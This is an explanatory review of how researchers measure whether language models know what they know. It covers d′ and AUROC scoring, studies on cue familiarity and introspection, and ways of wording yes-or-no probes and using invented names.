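Li and colleagues also conclude from this test and others that models are much less self-aware than people. Even the lowest-scoring of three groups of people beat the median model by 50.6%. But the researchers assigned people a score of 100% for recognising their own writing, after three pilot participants made no mistakes. Each person also answered only 15 of the knowledge-boundary questions.

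The test could still be useful if evaluators reported its hits and false alarms separately. Anyone could then calculate d′ from the same replies.

### An earlier test with unanswerable questions

The SelfAware test, from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023), mixes 2,337 answerable questions with 1,032 that have no definite answer, such as "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" A program compares each reply with a list of sentences that express uncertainty, and counts the model as unsure if the reply is similar enough.

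The F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model was unsure about with the share of its unsure answers that were to unanswerable questions. GPT-4 scored 75.5% on a sample of 100 questions, and two volunteers averaged 84.9%. A model that was unsure about every question would score about 47% on the full set.

This measures whether a model recognises questions that nobody can answer, which it could do from the question alone, without any information about its own knowledge. The scoring can also penalise honesty, because it counts "I don't know" as a mistake on any answerable question, even one the model can't answer. GPT-4 answered only 42.6% of the answerable questions correctly, so it would have been marked wrong for admitting that it didn't know one of the rest.

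### What d′ depends on

d′ removes the effect of a general readiness to say yes, but it still depends on which questions the evaluator chooses. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 easy questions correctly and says yes to 95 of them, and answers 10 of 100 obscure questions correctly and says yes to 10 of them. Within each set, it says yes no more often to the questions it answers correctly than to the ones it gets wrong, so d′ is 0. If the evaluator combines the two sets, the hit rate is 87%, the false-alarm rate is 14% and d′ is 2.2. This high score comes entirely from the model's ability to tell easy questions from obscure ones.

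Park and colleagues worried about a version of this problem, in which a model learns that it is better at questions about actors than at questions about historical events. They therefore tested their trained models on three other collections of factual questions, and d′ improved on all of them. The models probably hadn't learned something peculiar to TriviaQA, then, but they may still have learned to spot easy questions in general, since the other collections also mix easy and hard ones.

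The choice of questions can change which model looks better. On trivia, the untrained 7B Qwen model had a much higher d′ than the 3B model, 0.64 compared with 0.29. On grade-school science questions, the 7B model had the lower d′, 0.19 compared with 0.25. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a similar difference between reasoning and factual questions. The two sets also differed in format, one multiple choice and the other short answer, so the researchers made a version of each in the other format to separate the effect of format from that of content.

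The number of mistakes a model makes also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 6.8% of the trivia questions wrong, so its false-alarm rate comes from a small part of the test. If a model says yes to every question it gets right, Φ⁻¹(H) is infinite and d′ is unusable. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) mentions standard corrections for such extreme rates. A common one adds half a reply to each count of yeses and one to each total, which makes d′ finite but can change it substantially when there are few replies. Extreme rates also affect AUROC. In a test of whether models could tell "imagined" items from "perceived" ones, *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found hit rates so close to 100% that differences in AUROC reflected only the models' false-alarm rates.

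Another reason it is hard to compare models with very different accuracy is that sensitivity to one's own errors depends heavily on how well one does the task, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out. Psychologists often correct for this with a related measure, meta-d′. But meta-d′ requires a task with two possible answers, and both Park and colleagues and Cacioli reject using it for open questions such as "Which city does David Soul come from?" So it isn't clear that a trained 3B model with 51% accuracy and a d′ of 1.02 has better self-knowledge than Claude, which has 93% accuracy and a d′ of 0.95.

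The formula for d′ also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, and they may not be. In Cacioli's data, the confidence of Mistral-7B varied more on right answers than on wrong ones. If that model said yes at a strict threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, its d′ would be about 1.29. At a loose threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 90%, its d′ would be about 0.72, even though its underlying confidence would be the same. That difference is larger than the one between GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini had the strongest tendency to say yes of the commercial models, so unequal widths could explain part of its low d′. They could instead have raised its d′, since the confidence of Llama-3-8B-Base varied more on wrong answers. Reporting AUROC alongside d′ helps, because AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold.

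Marking errors can distort the scores too. If an evaluator marks a correct direct answer as wrong, the model's accurate yes is counted as a false alarm. Cacioli revised earlier results after discovering that an automatic marker had marked 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's as wrong, largely because it failed to detect correct answers inside longer sentences. With better marking, Mistral-7B dropped from first to third among the four models ranked by how informative their confidence was.

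Even a high and carefully measured d′ doesn't show that a model inspects itself. A model could predict many of its successes from familiar words in the question alone. When Xia and colleagues tried to predict which words a model would fail to name, the average failure rate of five other models on the same word was a better predictor than any of their probes of the model's internal activity. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour fitted other models about as well as the models that gave them. A model could therefore reach a fairly high d′ by judging which questions are hard for language models in general.

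## What a model's yes or no is based on

Even a high d′ doesn't show how a model arrives at its yes. Suppose a model correctly says that it knows which city David Soul comes from. It may have tried to answer the question and come up with "Chicago". It may have recognised his name. It may have judged that language models usually know where well-known actors come from. Or it may have responded to an internal signal that marks the fact as one it knows.

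The reply is about the model in all four cases, but the last is the only one in which the model examines its own state to answer. The difference matters to evaluators because each method fails on different questions. A model that relies on whether it recognizes a name will claim to know obscure facts about famous people. If it relies instead on what models usually know, it will deny knowing facts that only it has learned.

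### Trying to answer the question

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people answer questions about their beliefs by considering the world. Someone asked "Do you believe there will be a third world war?" thinks about armies, treaties and rival governments, just as they would if asked "Will there be a third world war?" If they conclude that there will, they can say they believe it without searching their mind for the belief. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because people look through the question about the mind to the question about the world.

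Alex Byrne explains in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018) why this reasoning works, even though it seems bad because facts about armies are not facts about anyone's mind. He describes people as following the rule "if p, believe that you believe p". To follow it, a person must first conclude that p is true, and anyone who has concluded that already believes it. Their belief about themselves is therefore true even if p is false, so someone who wrongly expects a war is still right to say that they expect one.

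Knowledge has no such safeguard, because someone who concludes that David Soul comes from Liverpool can truthfully say they believe it, but not that they know it. The question "Do you know which city he comes from?" also doesn't name a city, so the person has to think of one and then judge whether it is right. If none comes to mind, they may still have the fact but be unable to retrieve it, like the model that recognised "unilateralism" but denied knowing the word.

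Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, compared having a model judge an answer with having it predict in advance whether it would succeed. They used Anthropic models that are now old. To test judgement, they had a model write an answer, then showed it the question and the answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They regard this as a question about the world, since the truth of an answer doesn't depend on who gave it. The model also couldn't tell that the answer was its own. Without worked examples, it usually gave "true" a probability close to 50%. It was better at separating right short answers from wrong ones when it was also shown several of its other attempts at the question.

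To test prediction, they first had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and counted the correct answers. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the share that were correct. On new trivia questions, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, the AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.624 on maths word problems and 0.606 on completing stories.

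The prediction seems to depend partly on whether the model can find an answer. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model predicted an 18% chance of success. The prediction rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. The article contains the answer, but the model might have responded to words it shares with the question. A test with hints for maths problems suggests that shared words are not the whole explanation. Hints that led to the right solution produced higher predictions than hints that led to a wrong solution of the same problem, although the wrong hints misled the model to some extent.

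A model can use an answer without writing it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Texas became active before the model wrote "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". A model might similarly arrive at "Chicago" internally and use it to decide whether to say yes.

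It is less clear that models try to answer first when someone asks what they know. In Park and colleagues' test, Llama3.2 3B said yes only slightly more often for trivia questions it could answer than for those it couldn't. If it did try to answer first, the attempt had little effect on whether it said yes.

A model that decides between yes and no by first trying to produce an answer may also say yes too often, since it can nearly always produce the name of some city. This method works only if the model can judge the name it produces. GPT 5.2's many false yeses on trivia would fit a model that produces answers easily and rarely rejects them, but familiar names could have led to those yeses instead.

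### Models that reason before replying

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. If asked whether it knows where David Soul was born, a model could write "David Soul was born in Chicago" in its reasoning and then reply "Yes". This is a self-report question, but the model has answered the direct question first and then judged its own answer. Its yes is closer to Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false judgement than to their prediction before answering.

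If a model names the city in its written reasoning before saying yes, the city is better evidence than the yes that the model has the fact, provided the evaluator can read the reasoning. The same is true of a reply of "Yes, Chicago". The yes is also poor evidence that the model could have told in advance whether it knew the answer. That matters to someone who wants a quick way to decide when to look things up, because the model has already done the work of answering. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did not let models reason in writing before predicting their own behaviour, though the reason they gave was that they expected basic introspection to work without it.

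A model's explanation doesn't settle what its yes or no was based on. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, gave models a choice between answering a question and passing it to a teammate. Claude Opus 4.1 often explained its choices without being asked, but its explanations frequently contradicted each other from one response to the next.

### Recognising the name

People often feel that they know an answer before they have retrieved it, which psychologists call a *feeling of knowing*. One source is *cue familiarity*, judging that one knows an answer because the words of the question are familiar.

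In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter showed people unfamiliar arithmetic problems, some of them many times. Each time, people had less than a second to choose between recalling the answer and working it out. The more often they had seen a problem, the more often they chose to recall. Reder and Ritter then presented familiar pairs of numbers with a different operation between them. People had never learned the answers to these new problems, but they still tended to choose recall if they had often seen the numbers together, so their quick feeling of knowing came from familiarity with the numbers in the question rather than from memory of the answer.

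Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found something similar inside language models. They asked the small open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each active on only some inputs. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. A few features were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones, and this held across all four types of name. One responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another to the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

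These features affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature instead, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, an unknown name. They used random features as a comparison.

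They also asked the model a self-report question, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", and repeated it with other names. The model favoured yes even for names it didn't know. Strengthening the "unknown" feature on known names made yes less likely relative to no, and strengthening the "known" feature on unknown names made it slightly more likely. This is the most direct evidence that recognising a name contributes to a yes.

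The experiment has limits. "Do you know the player LeBron James?" asks about familiarity with a person, so it is natural to answer it by recognising the name. The model might answer "Do you know which city LeBron James comes from?" in a different way. The model also had facts about the "known" names, so the features could be tracking those facts rather than the familiarity of the name. And the researchers had to intervene strongly, adding activity about twice as large as normal.

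To separate the two explanations, researchers need names that are familiar but come with few facts. Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku provides some evidence. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declines unfamiliar questions by default, and features for known names override that default. The researchers asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, and the model declined to answer. When they activated the familiarity features, it made up details about him.

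This could go wrong without anyone interfering. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to switch off the model's tendency to decline, even if the model doesn't have the fact the user wants. The same familiarity could lead the model to answer yes falsely when asked whether it knows that fact.

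Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from that quarter. The example shows that recognition can override declining in this model, but not how often that happens.

Recognition may also affect whether the model can answer questions about a name. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, strengthening the "unknown" feature made later parts of the model, including those that normally retrieve facts about the name, attend less to it. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar could therefore answer "no" when asked whether it knows the name, and also fail to answer a factual question about it. Because the two replies would match, the model would seem to have good self-knowledge, even though one mistake had caused both.

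### A general picture of what models know

A model might also judge how hard a question is for people or for language models, and assume that its own ability is typical. It could do this with no information about itself except that it is a language model.

*Strangers to Themselves* tested for this by changing who the question was about. One of its nine tests was about knowledge. Twelve model versions answered multiple-choice questions in subjects like those taught at school and university, and predicted the share they would get right in each subject. The table shows how closely different predictions followed a model's actual results from subject to subject. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

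| Source of the prediction | Given only a description | Given the actual questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| The model, about capable AI in general | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average of other models, each about itself | −0.10 | 0.62 |

Seeing the questions made the model's predictions much better, but asking it to predict its own results rather than those of AI in general made almost no difference. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was better than the model's own prediction, though this may be partly because averaging cancels out individual errors. Using other models' actual scores as the prediction worked best, with a correlation of 0.83.

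These results are consistent with models relying on a general sense of which subjects are hard, but they are a weak test of self-knowledge. Mostly the same subjects were hard for all the models. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates that only about 4% of the reliable variation in scores was specific to one model, so even excellent self-knowledge would have improved little on predictions based on general difficulty. Predictions for whole subjects also can't show whether a model knows which individual facts it has.

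Models differed much more on some of the other tests, such as whether a model breaks a company's rules under pressure. Self-knowledge should help more on those tests, yet across all nine, a model's predictions about itself correlated on average at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Letting the largest models reason first improved some of their predictions about themselves, but it also improved their predictions about AI in general. This suggests that reasoning helped them work through the questions but did little for their self-knowledge.

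Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a stricter comparison. They tested 21 open models on grammar and on predicting the next word. For each pair of sentences, they measured which one a model gave the higher probability, and by how much, and treated this as what the model knew. They then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it preferred each answer.

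If a model's answers are based on its own knowledge, they should match its own probabilities more closely than another model's. But similar models have similar probabilities, so Song and colleagues included models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, and tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities more closely than similarity would explain.

In the grammar test, a model's answers followed its own probabilities no more closely than those of nearly identical models. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, even between a model's answers and its own probabilities. After adjustment for similarity between models, a model's answers fit the probabilities of less similar models slightly better than its own. The models got most of the grammar questions right whether judged by their answers or their probabilities, so they must have understood the prompts.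 A second experiment included texts that were nonsense or random words, which had no right answer that could make the models agree. Even on these, a model's answers fit its own probabilities no better than those of other models.

The main objection is that the prompts were about English rather than about the model. A model can answer "Which sentence is better?" from anything it has learned about grammar, including textbook rules. The result shows that a model can have two sources of grammatical knowledge that don't agree closely. It is weaker evidence about how a model responds when asked what it knows. The study also did not test closed commercial models or models trained to report on themselves.

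Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, which had the same size and design but were trained on different collections of text. Each model learned to predict its own chance of answering a trivia question correctly. The researchers then selected the questions that only one model could answer. The table shows the average chance of success that each model predicted for itself on these questions.

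| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's prediction | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B's prediction | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher predictions to the questions that it could answer itself. General difficulty can't explain this pattern, because if one set of questions were easier, both models should have given that set higher predictions. But the difference was only about six percentage points, so most of what the predictions captured may have been common to both models.

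Each model had also trained on its own record of successes, so it could have learned which topics it was good at without using any access to its own knowledge. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained both models on each record. A model with special access to what it knows should predict its own record better than the other model does. B did, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with A's 0.846, but on A's record the two were equal at 0.863.

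### Access to the model's own states

Binder and colleagues tried to show that a model can know things about itself that another model can't learn from watching it. They asked models how they would behave in imagined situations. For example, they might ask a model for the second character of the word it would write next after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They could check the answer by giving the model the unfinished sentence in a separate conversation.

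Models were bad at predicting their own behaviour at first, so Binder and colleagues trained each one on 30,000 examples of how it behaved. They also trained other models on the same examples, to see whether these could learn to predict each model as well as it predicted itself.

| Model whose behaviour was the target | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
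|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama but predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama itself did. More examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about its old behaviour.

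Song and colleagues object that these comparisons don't account for how similar the models are. Any model very similar to Llama might share its advantage in predicting Llama's behavior. The advantage also disappeared in some tasks. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer under pressure with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Models also couldn't predict features of their longer responses, such as whether a film review they wrote would be positive.

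Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out internally what it would write, then reads off the second character. This would explain why long responses are too hard to predict. It would also mean that the model succeeds by trying the task, much as a person, on Evans's account, answers a question about their beliefs by considering the world. A model could therefore have an advantage in predicting itself because only it can run itself, even if it doesn't observe any of its own states.

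Binder and colleagues point out a further difficulty with questions about knowledge. The second character of a model's answer depends only on what the model would write, but whether the answer is correct also depends on the truth. Even a model with perfect access to its own states could learn from them only how strongly it leans towards an answer. If it had firmly but wrongly learned that David Soul comes from Liverpool, it would find a strong belief and report that it knew the city.

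### Acting on confidence

Models are trained on much human writing about knowing and not knowing, and can imitate it. Ackerman therefore tested whether models act on their confidence, using methods like those psychologists use with animals. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how well a teammate does on similar questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, trying to get as many right answers for the team as possible. A model that can tell what it knows should keep the questions it can answer and pass on the rest.

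Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's answers in an earlier test. After he controlled for the topic, the length of the question and other visible signs of difficulty, many of the models still tended to keep the questions they had got right, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3 in any of the 17 models or four sets of questions.

For some models, the probabilities behind their multiple-choice answers were also available, which allowed a more sensitive test because a model can be confident and wrong. A model that spread its probability over several options in the earlier test was more likely to delegate the question, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. This suggests that some signal related to those probabilities influences the decision. The model doesn't need to generate competing answers when it decides, since models could also succeed in a version where they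 only said whether they would answer or delegate.

The models relied on other cues too. Ackerman asked them what share of college-educated people would know each answer. That estimate and the question's visible features together were often at least as good as the model's own earlier performance at predicting whether it would delegate. Some cues misled the models. For example, several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever got a team score higher than both its own score and its teammate's.

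The remaining correlation may not come from an internal signal. Ackerman controlled for how hard the questions were for people, but a question can be easy for people and hard for language models. A model that knows what language models generally find hard could recognize such questions without such a signal. To rule this out, a researcher would also need to control for how well other models did on each question.

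Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell which answer it would give. The model sees a question again, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one without seeing what it chose before. Ackerman also told models that their earlier answer had been lost and asked them to choose again, to measure how often answers change anyway. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as much as they should have.

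Random guessing doesn't explain these changes. In an earlier report on the same games, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, GPT-4o switched to its previous second choice in 73% of the cases where it changed its answer to a factual question. Picking at random among the three other options would give about 33%. But being able to avoid an earlier answer is different from knowing whether it was right, and the models that did well in one game often didn't do well in the other.

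*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests access to internal states more directly. In its main experiments, researchers add the pattern of activity for a concept to a model's internal activity, then ask the model whether it notices an unusual thought. The best models could sometimes name the concept, but usually didn't. Noticing the concept doesn't show that a model can tell which facts it has, because the added concept is active at that moment, while a fact about David Soul stays in the weights until a question brings it up. The paper also cites a separation between recognising a name and retrieving facts, which bears more directly on knowledge. That separation supports cue familiarity as the basis for a yes or no at least as much as it supports access to stored facts.

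### Telling the routes apart

The routes give similar replies to most ordinary questions, because famous people have familiar names, models have many facts about them, and other models know those facts too. To find out which route a model uses, an evaluator needs questions where the familiarity of the name, the model's own knowledge and other models' knowledge would lead to different replies. The table shows the replies to expect from a model that uses only one route.

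| Route | Familiar name, missing fact | Newly taught fact about an unknown person | Another model's guess about what this model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to answer | "No", unless a convincing wrong answer comes up | "Yes" | Worse than the model's own reply |
| Cue familiarity | "Yes" | "Yes", but also to untaught facts about the same person | About as good, if both models find the same names familiar |
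| General picture | "Yes", if models usually know facts of that kind | "No" | About as good |
| Access to its own states | "No", unless the model is confident of a wrong answer | "Yes" | Worse than the model's own reply |

One experiment could test most of these predictions. A researcher invents 200 people and teaches a model which city each comes from, but not which instrument each plays. The researcher then asks "Do you know which city Mira Tolland comes from?" and "Do you know which instrument Mira Tolland plays?", and also asks for the city and the instrument directly. A model that bases its yes or no on the person's name should say yes equally often to both knowledge questions, while one that bases it on what models usually know should say no to both. Only a model that tries to answer the direct question, or has access to its own states, should say yes to the city and no to the instrument.

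The researcher should also ask about a second group of invented people, whose instruments the model has learned but whose cities it hasn't. Otherwise, the model might answer yes more often to the city questions just because it tends to answer yes about cities, whether or not it has learned them. Putting the same questions to a copy of the model that never learned the new facts would show how much of the pattern was there before the model learned them.

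Park and colleagues' experiment with invented facts hints at what might happen. Teaching a small model the facts made it say yes more often, both to questions it could now answer and to questions it still couldn't. Cue familiarity predicts this if the training made the names and events in both kinds of question familiar. If the model were relying on a general picture of what models know, we wouldn't expect the rise, because no other model knew these facts.

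A reply based on trying to answer the question is harder to distinguish from one based on access to the model's own states, because the two explanations predict nearly the same replies. With an open model, a researcher could suppress the parts that fetch facts about a name, like those Ferrando and colleagues identified. If the model could no longer name the city but still said it knew the city, the yes could not have come from a successful attempt to answer. It might have come from a separate signal about stored facts or from the familiar name, and the instrument questions would help tell these two apart.

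A model could also base its answer on several things at once, as Ackerman's models seemed to when they responded both to their own confidence and to visible signs of difficulty. The mix might vary by question. A famous name alone could be enough for a yes, while for an obscure person the model might say yes only if it retrieved an answer. A test on obscure people would then make a yes about a famous person seem more reliable than it is.

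## How to word a probe for each reading

An evaluator can choose the wording of a question but not what the model bases its yes or no on. Published studies that seem to ask models the same thing word the question quite differently, and some wordings are easier than others to interpret as requests.

### Wordings in published studies

Park and colleagues ask "Do you know the answer to the following question?" and tell the model to return just "Yes" if it knows and is sure, or "No" if it doesn't know or is uncertain. Limiting the reply this way makes the literal reading much more likely than it is with the bare question. But they don't tell the model that the answer is unwanted, so a "Yes" could still be a promise to give it next. They also require the model to be sure, which the direct question doesn't, so some mismatches may come from these different standards.

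Wang and colleagues ask "Do you need additional information to answer this question?", where a yes means the model lacks something. This wording avoids sounding like a request for the answer, but it can sound like an offer of help, as "Do you need a hand?" does. A model that takes it as an offer might say yes whenever more information could help, even if it already knows the answer. Some questions also require more information no matter who answers them, such as "Who won the final?" when the final hasn't been specified.

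AwarenessBench, by Li and colleagues, asks models the yes-no question "Do you think you know how to solve this problem?" This wording invites the literal reading, but "do you think" makes a yes true whenever the model believes it can solve the problem, even if it can't. Someone can also know how to solve a problem and still make an arithmetic mistake. Since the test compares the reply with whether the answer was right, it would be clearer to ask the model whether its answer would be right.

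Park and colleagues' other format, the direct question with "I don't know" allowed, is a plain request with only one reading, and the evaluator can check any answer the model gives. But the score mixes knowledge with willingness to guess. After training in self-report, Qwen2.5 3B answered 51.2% of trivia questions correctly when it had to answer, but 40.9% when it could say "I don't know", so it probably withheld right answers to about one question in ten.

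### A prompt for each purpose

The table gives one prompt for each of three things an evaluator might want to find out. None of these wordings suits every purpose.

| Purpose | Prompt | Scoring | What the result can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| To measure knowledge of X | "Which city does David Soul come from? Reply with the name of the city only." | Compare the reply with a list of accepted answers. Report the share correct. | Whether the model could have told in advance that it would be right. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact in every form. |
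| To measure self-knowledge | "Do you know which city David Soul comes from? Do not give the answer. This conversation ends with your reply. Say yes if you would name the right city when asked, and no if you would not. Reply with Yes or No only." | Ask the direct question in a separate conversation. Report the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and d′. | What the model based its reply on. A high d′ could come from judging which questions are hard. |
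| To see how the model takes the question | "Do you know which city David Soul comes from?" | Leave the reply free and sort it by type: yes or no alone, yes with a city, a city alone, or something else. | Whether the model knows the city, unless the reply names it. An opening "yes" may be only politeness. |

In the self-knowledge prompt, "Do not give the answer" makes clear that the question is not a request for the city. The sentence about the conversation ending is there because a model could otherwise say "yes" as a promise to name the city next, or "no" to invite the user to tell it some news. The next sentence defines what counts as knowing, so that the model and the evaluator use the same standard.

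A model told not to give an answer might infer that the information is sensitive and so be more likely to say no. An evaluator can check for this by using a milder wording, such as "I don't need the answer", for some of the questions.

The direct question belongs in a separate conversation, as in Park and colleagues' test, so that neither reply affects the other. A model's earlier yes-no answers may also affect its later ones, so the safest arrangement is one question per conversation. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies this effect by asking pairs of questions in both orders, such as whether a tomato is a fruit and whether it is a vegetable.

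Clark's types cover most free replies, but models also give some that his shopkeepers had little reason to give. "Yes! Would you like me to tell you?" answers the literal question and treats it as possibly also a request for the answer. "No, but it may be Chicago" denies knowledge but still gives an answer. An evaluator who records these only as "yes" and "no" loses the information that the free reply was meant to capture.

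Sorting prompts by type would not replace wording them for each reading. A coding scheme in *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) classes "Can you write an essay?" as an indirect request, but it doesn't allow a prompt to be both an information-seeking question and indirect. "Do you know which city David Soul comes from?" is an indirect way to ask for information, so it fits the scheme badly.

### Leaning towards yes or no

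People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that this shifts answers by around 10%, and tests five models for the same tendency with questions about legal texts. One version of the questions offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions turned the first option into a yes-no question, such as "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

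GPT-4o chose the first option for 2,129 of the 3,394 English questions when the prompt gave both options, but said yes to only 1,249 of the plain yes-no versions. Braun concludes that models lean towards answering "no" in English, whether that means agreeing or disagreeing.

Braun's counts don't seem to support that conclusion. In reply to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", "no" means that the clause is valid. If GPT-4o had answered consistently, it would have said "no" 2,129 times, but it did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than consistency required. In every English yes-no version, all five models chose the first option less often than in the two-option version, whether that took a "yes" or a "no". They may have become more willing to reject a statement when the question contained it, or the two-option version may have favoured the option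 that came first.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models, including much more recent ones, on simple inferences. A typical prompt says that someone will probably be at a party and asks whether it is true that they might be there. Other prompts ask whether it is false, which reverses the right answer. Hasan and colleagues define bias as

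bias = (accuracy when yes is right) − (accuracy when no is right)

Scores run from −1 for a model that always says no to 1 for a model that always says yes. The results ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B to −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25. Qwen3 4B scored −0.57, so even models from one family leaned in opposite directions. An evaluator therefore has to measure each model's lean separately, because no single correction fits them all.

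The same formula applies to self-report questions, where "yes" is correct if the model can answer the direct question. Accuracy on the items the model can answer is the hit rate, and accuracy on the rest is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. For Park and colleagues' trivia results, this gives +0.72 for GPT 5.2 and −0.71 for Llama3.2 3B. These figures don't show whether a model's bias is about the word "yes" or about claiming knowledge. GPT 5.2, for example, might tend to say "yes", or it might claim knowledge too readily however the question is worded.

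*Swapped polarity* can separate these explanations. The evaluator asks both "Are you able to name the city that David Soul comes from?" and "Are you unable to name the city that David Soul comes from?", each with the request cancelled. A model that is too ready to claim knowledge will say yes to the first and no to the second, while one that favours the word "yes" will tend to say it to both. The evaluator can count a claim of knowledge only when the two replies are consistent, and report how often they aren't.

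It is better to compare "Are you unable to…?" with "Are you able to…?" than with "Do you know…?". People often use "Do you know…?" to request information but rarely use "Are you unable to…?" that way, so swapping one for the other would change the likely reading as well as the polarity.

The form of the negative also affects the answers. Models were right 52.3% of the time when Hasan and colleagues asked "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that…?", but 33.6% of the time when the questions used "not correct" or "not valid", which mean the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said yes to 23.5% of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 84.5% of those with "not". Hasan and colleagues suggest that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like an appeal for agreement. "Are you unable to…?" is therefore safer than "Do you not know…?"

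Even a clear negative made the task harder: accuracy was 71.0% for questions starting "Is it true that…?" and 58.4% for those starting "Is it false that…?" If a model contradicts itself when an evaluator rewords a question in the negative, it may have mishandled the negative rather than favoured "yes" or "no". A few questions with obvious answers, such as "Is Paris outside France?", would show how often the model mishandles negatives.

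### Invented names

Researchers who study people can catch false claims of knowledge by asking about things that don't exist. Some vocabulary tests ask learners which words on a list they know, but include invented words that look real. A learner who says yes to many of the invented words probably says yes too easily to real ones as well.

The usual correction assumes that learners say yes to every word they know, and that they say yes to real words they don't know as often as to invented ones. Let Y be the share of real words that get a yes, G the share of invented words that do, and k the share of real words the learner knows. Then

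Y = k + (1 − k)G

k = (Y − G) / (1 − G)

If a learner says yes to 80% of the real words and 20% of the invented ones, k is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%.

Survey researchers have done much the same with invented topics. In one American survey, about a third of people gave an opinion on a Public Affairs Act of 1975 that never existed. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion on it. Psychologists also ask people how familiar they are with each name on a list that includes invented ones, and call claiming to know the invented names *overclaiming*.

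For a language model, the correction's second assumption is doubtful. A model may answer no when it recognises that an invented name is unfamiliar, but answer yes to a question about a famous person even when it doesn't know the particular fact. GPT 5.2 answered yes to 92.6% of Park and colleagues' trivia questions. If it had also answered yes to 10% of questions about invented people, the formula would estimate that it knew 92% of the trivia answers, but it got 85% right. The formula would give 85% only if the model answered yes to about half of the questions about invented people.

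Invented names are still a useful check, because a model that often answers yes to questions about them isn't reporting stored facts. But a model that answers no to all of them has passed only an easy test, and the false-alarm rate on real questions matters more. A "no" is also hard to interpret, because it can mean either that the model lacks the fact or that no such person exists.

Inventing names takes care, since a made-up name may belong to an obscure real person who appears in the training data. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates names from the patterns of letter pairs in real ones. It then checks the city and country names against a geographical database and the web, and removes any that match a real place. *PhantomBench* (2026) combines words or parts of words from real terms and discards any result that appears in a very large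 collection of web text.

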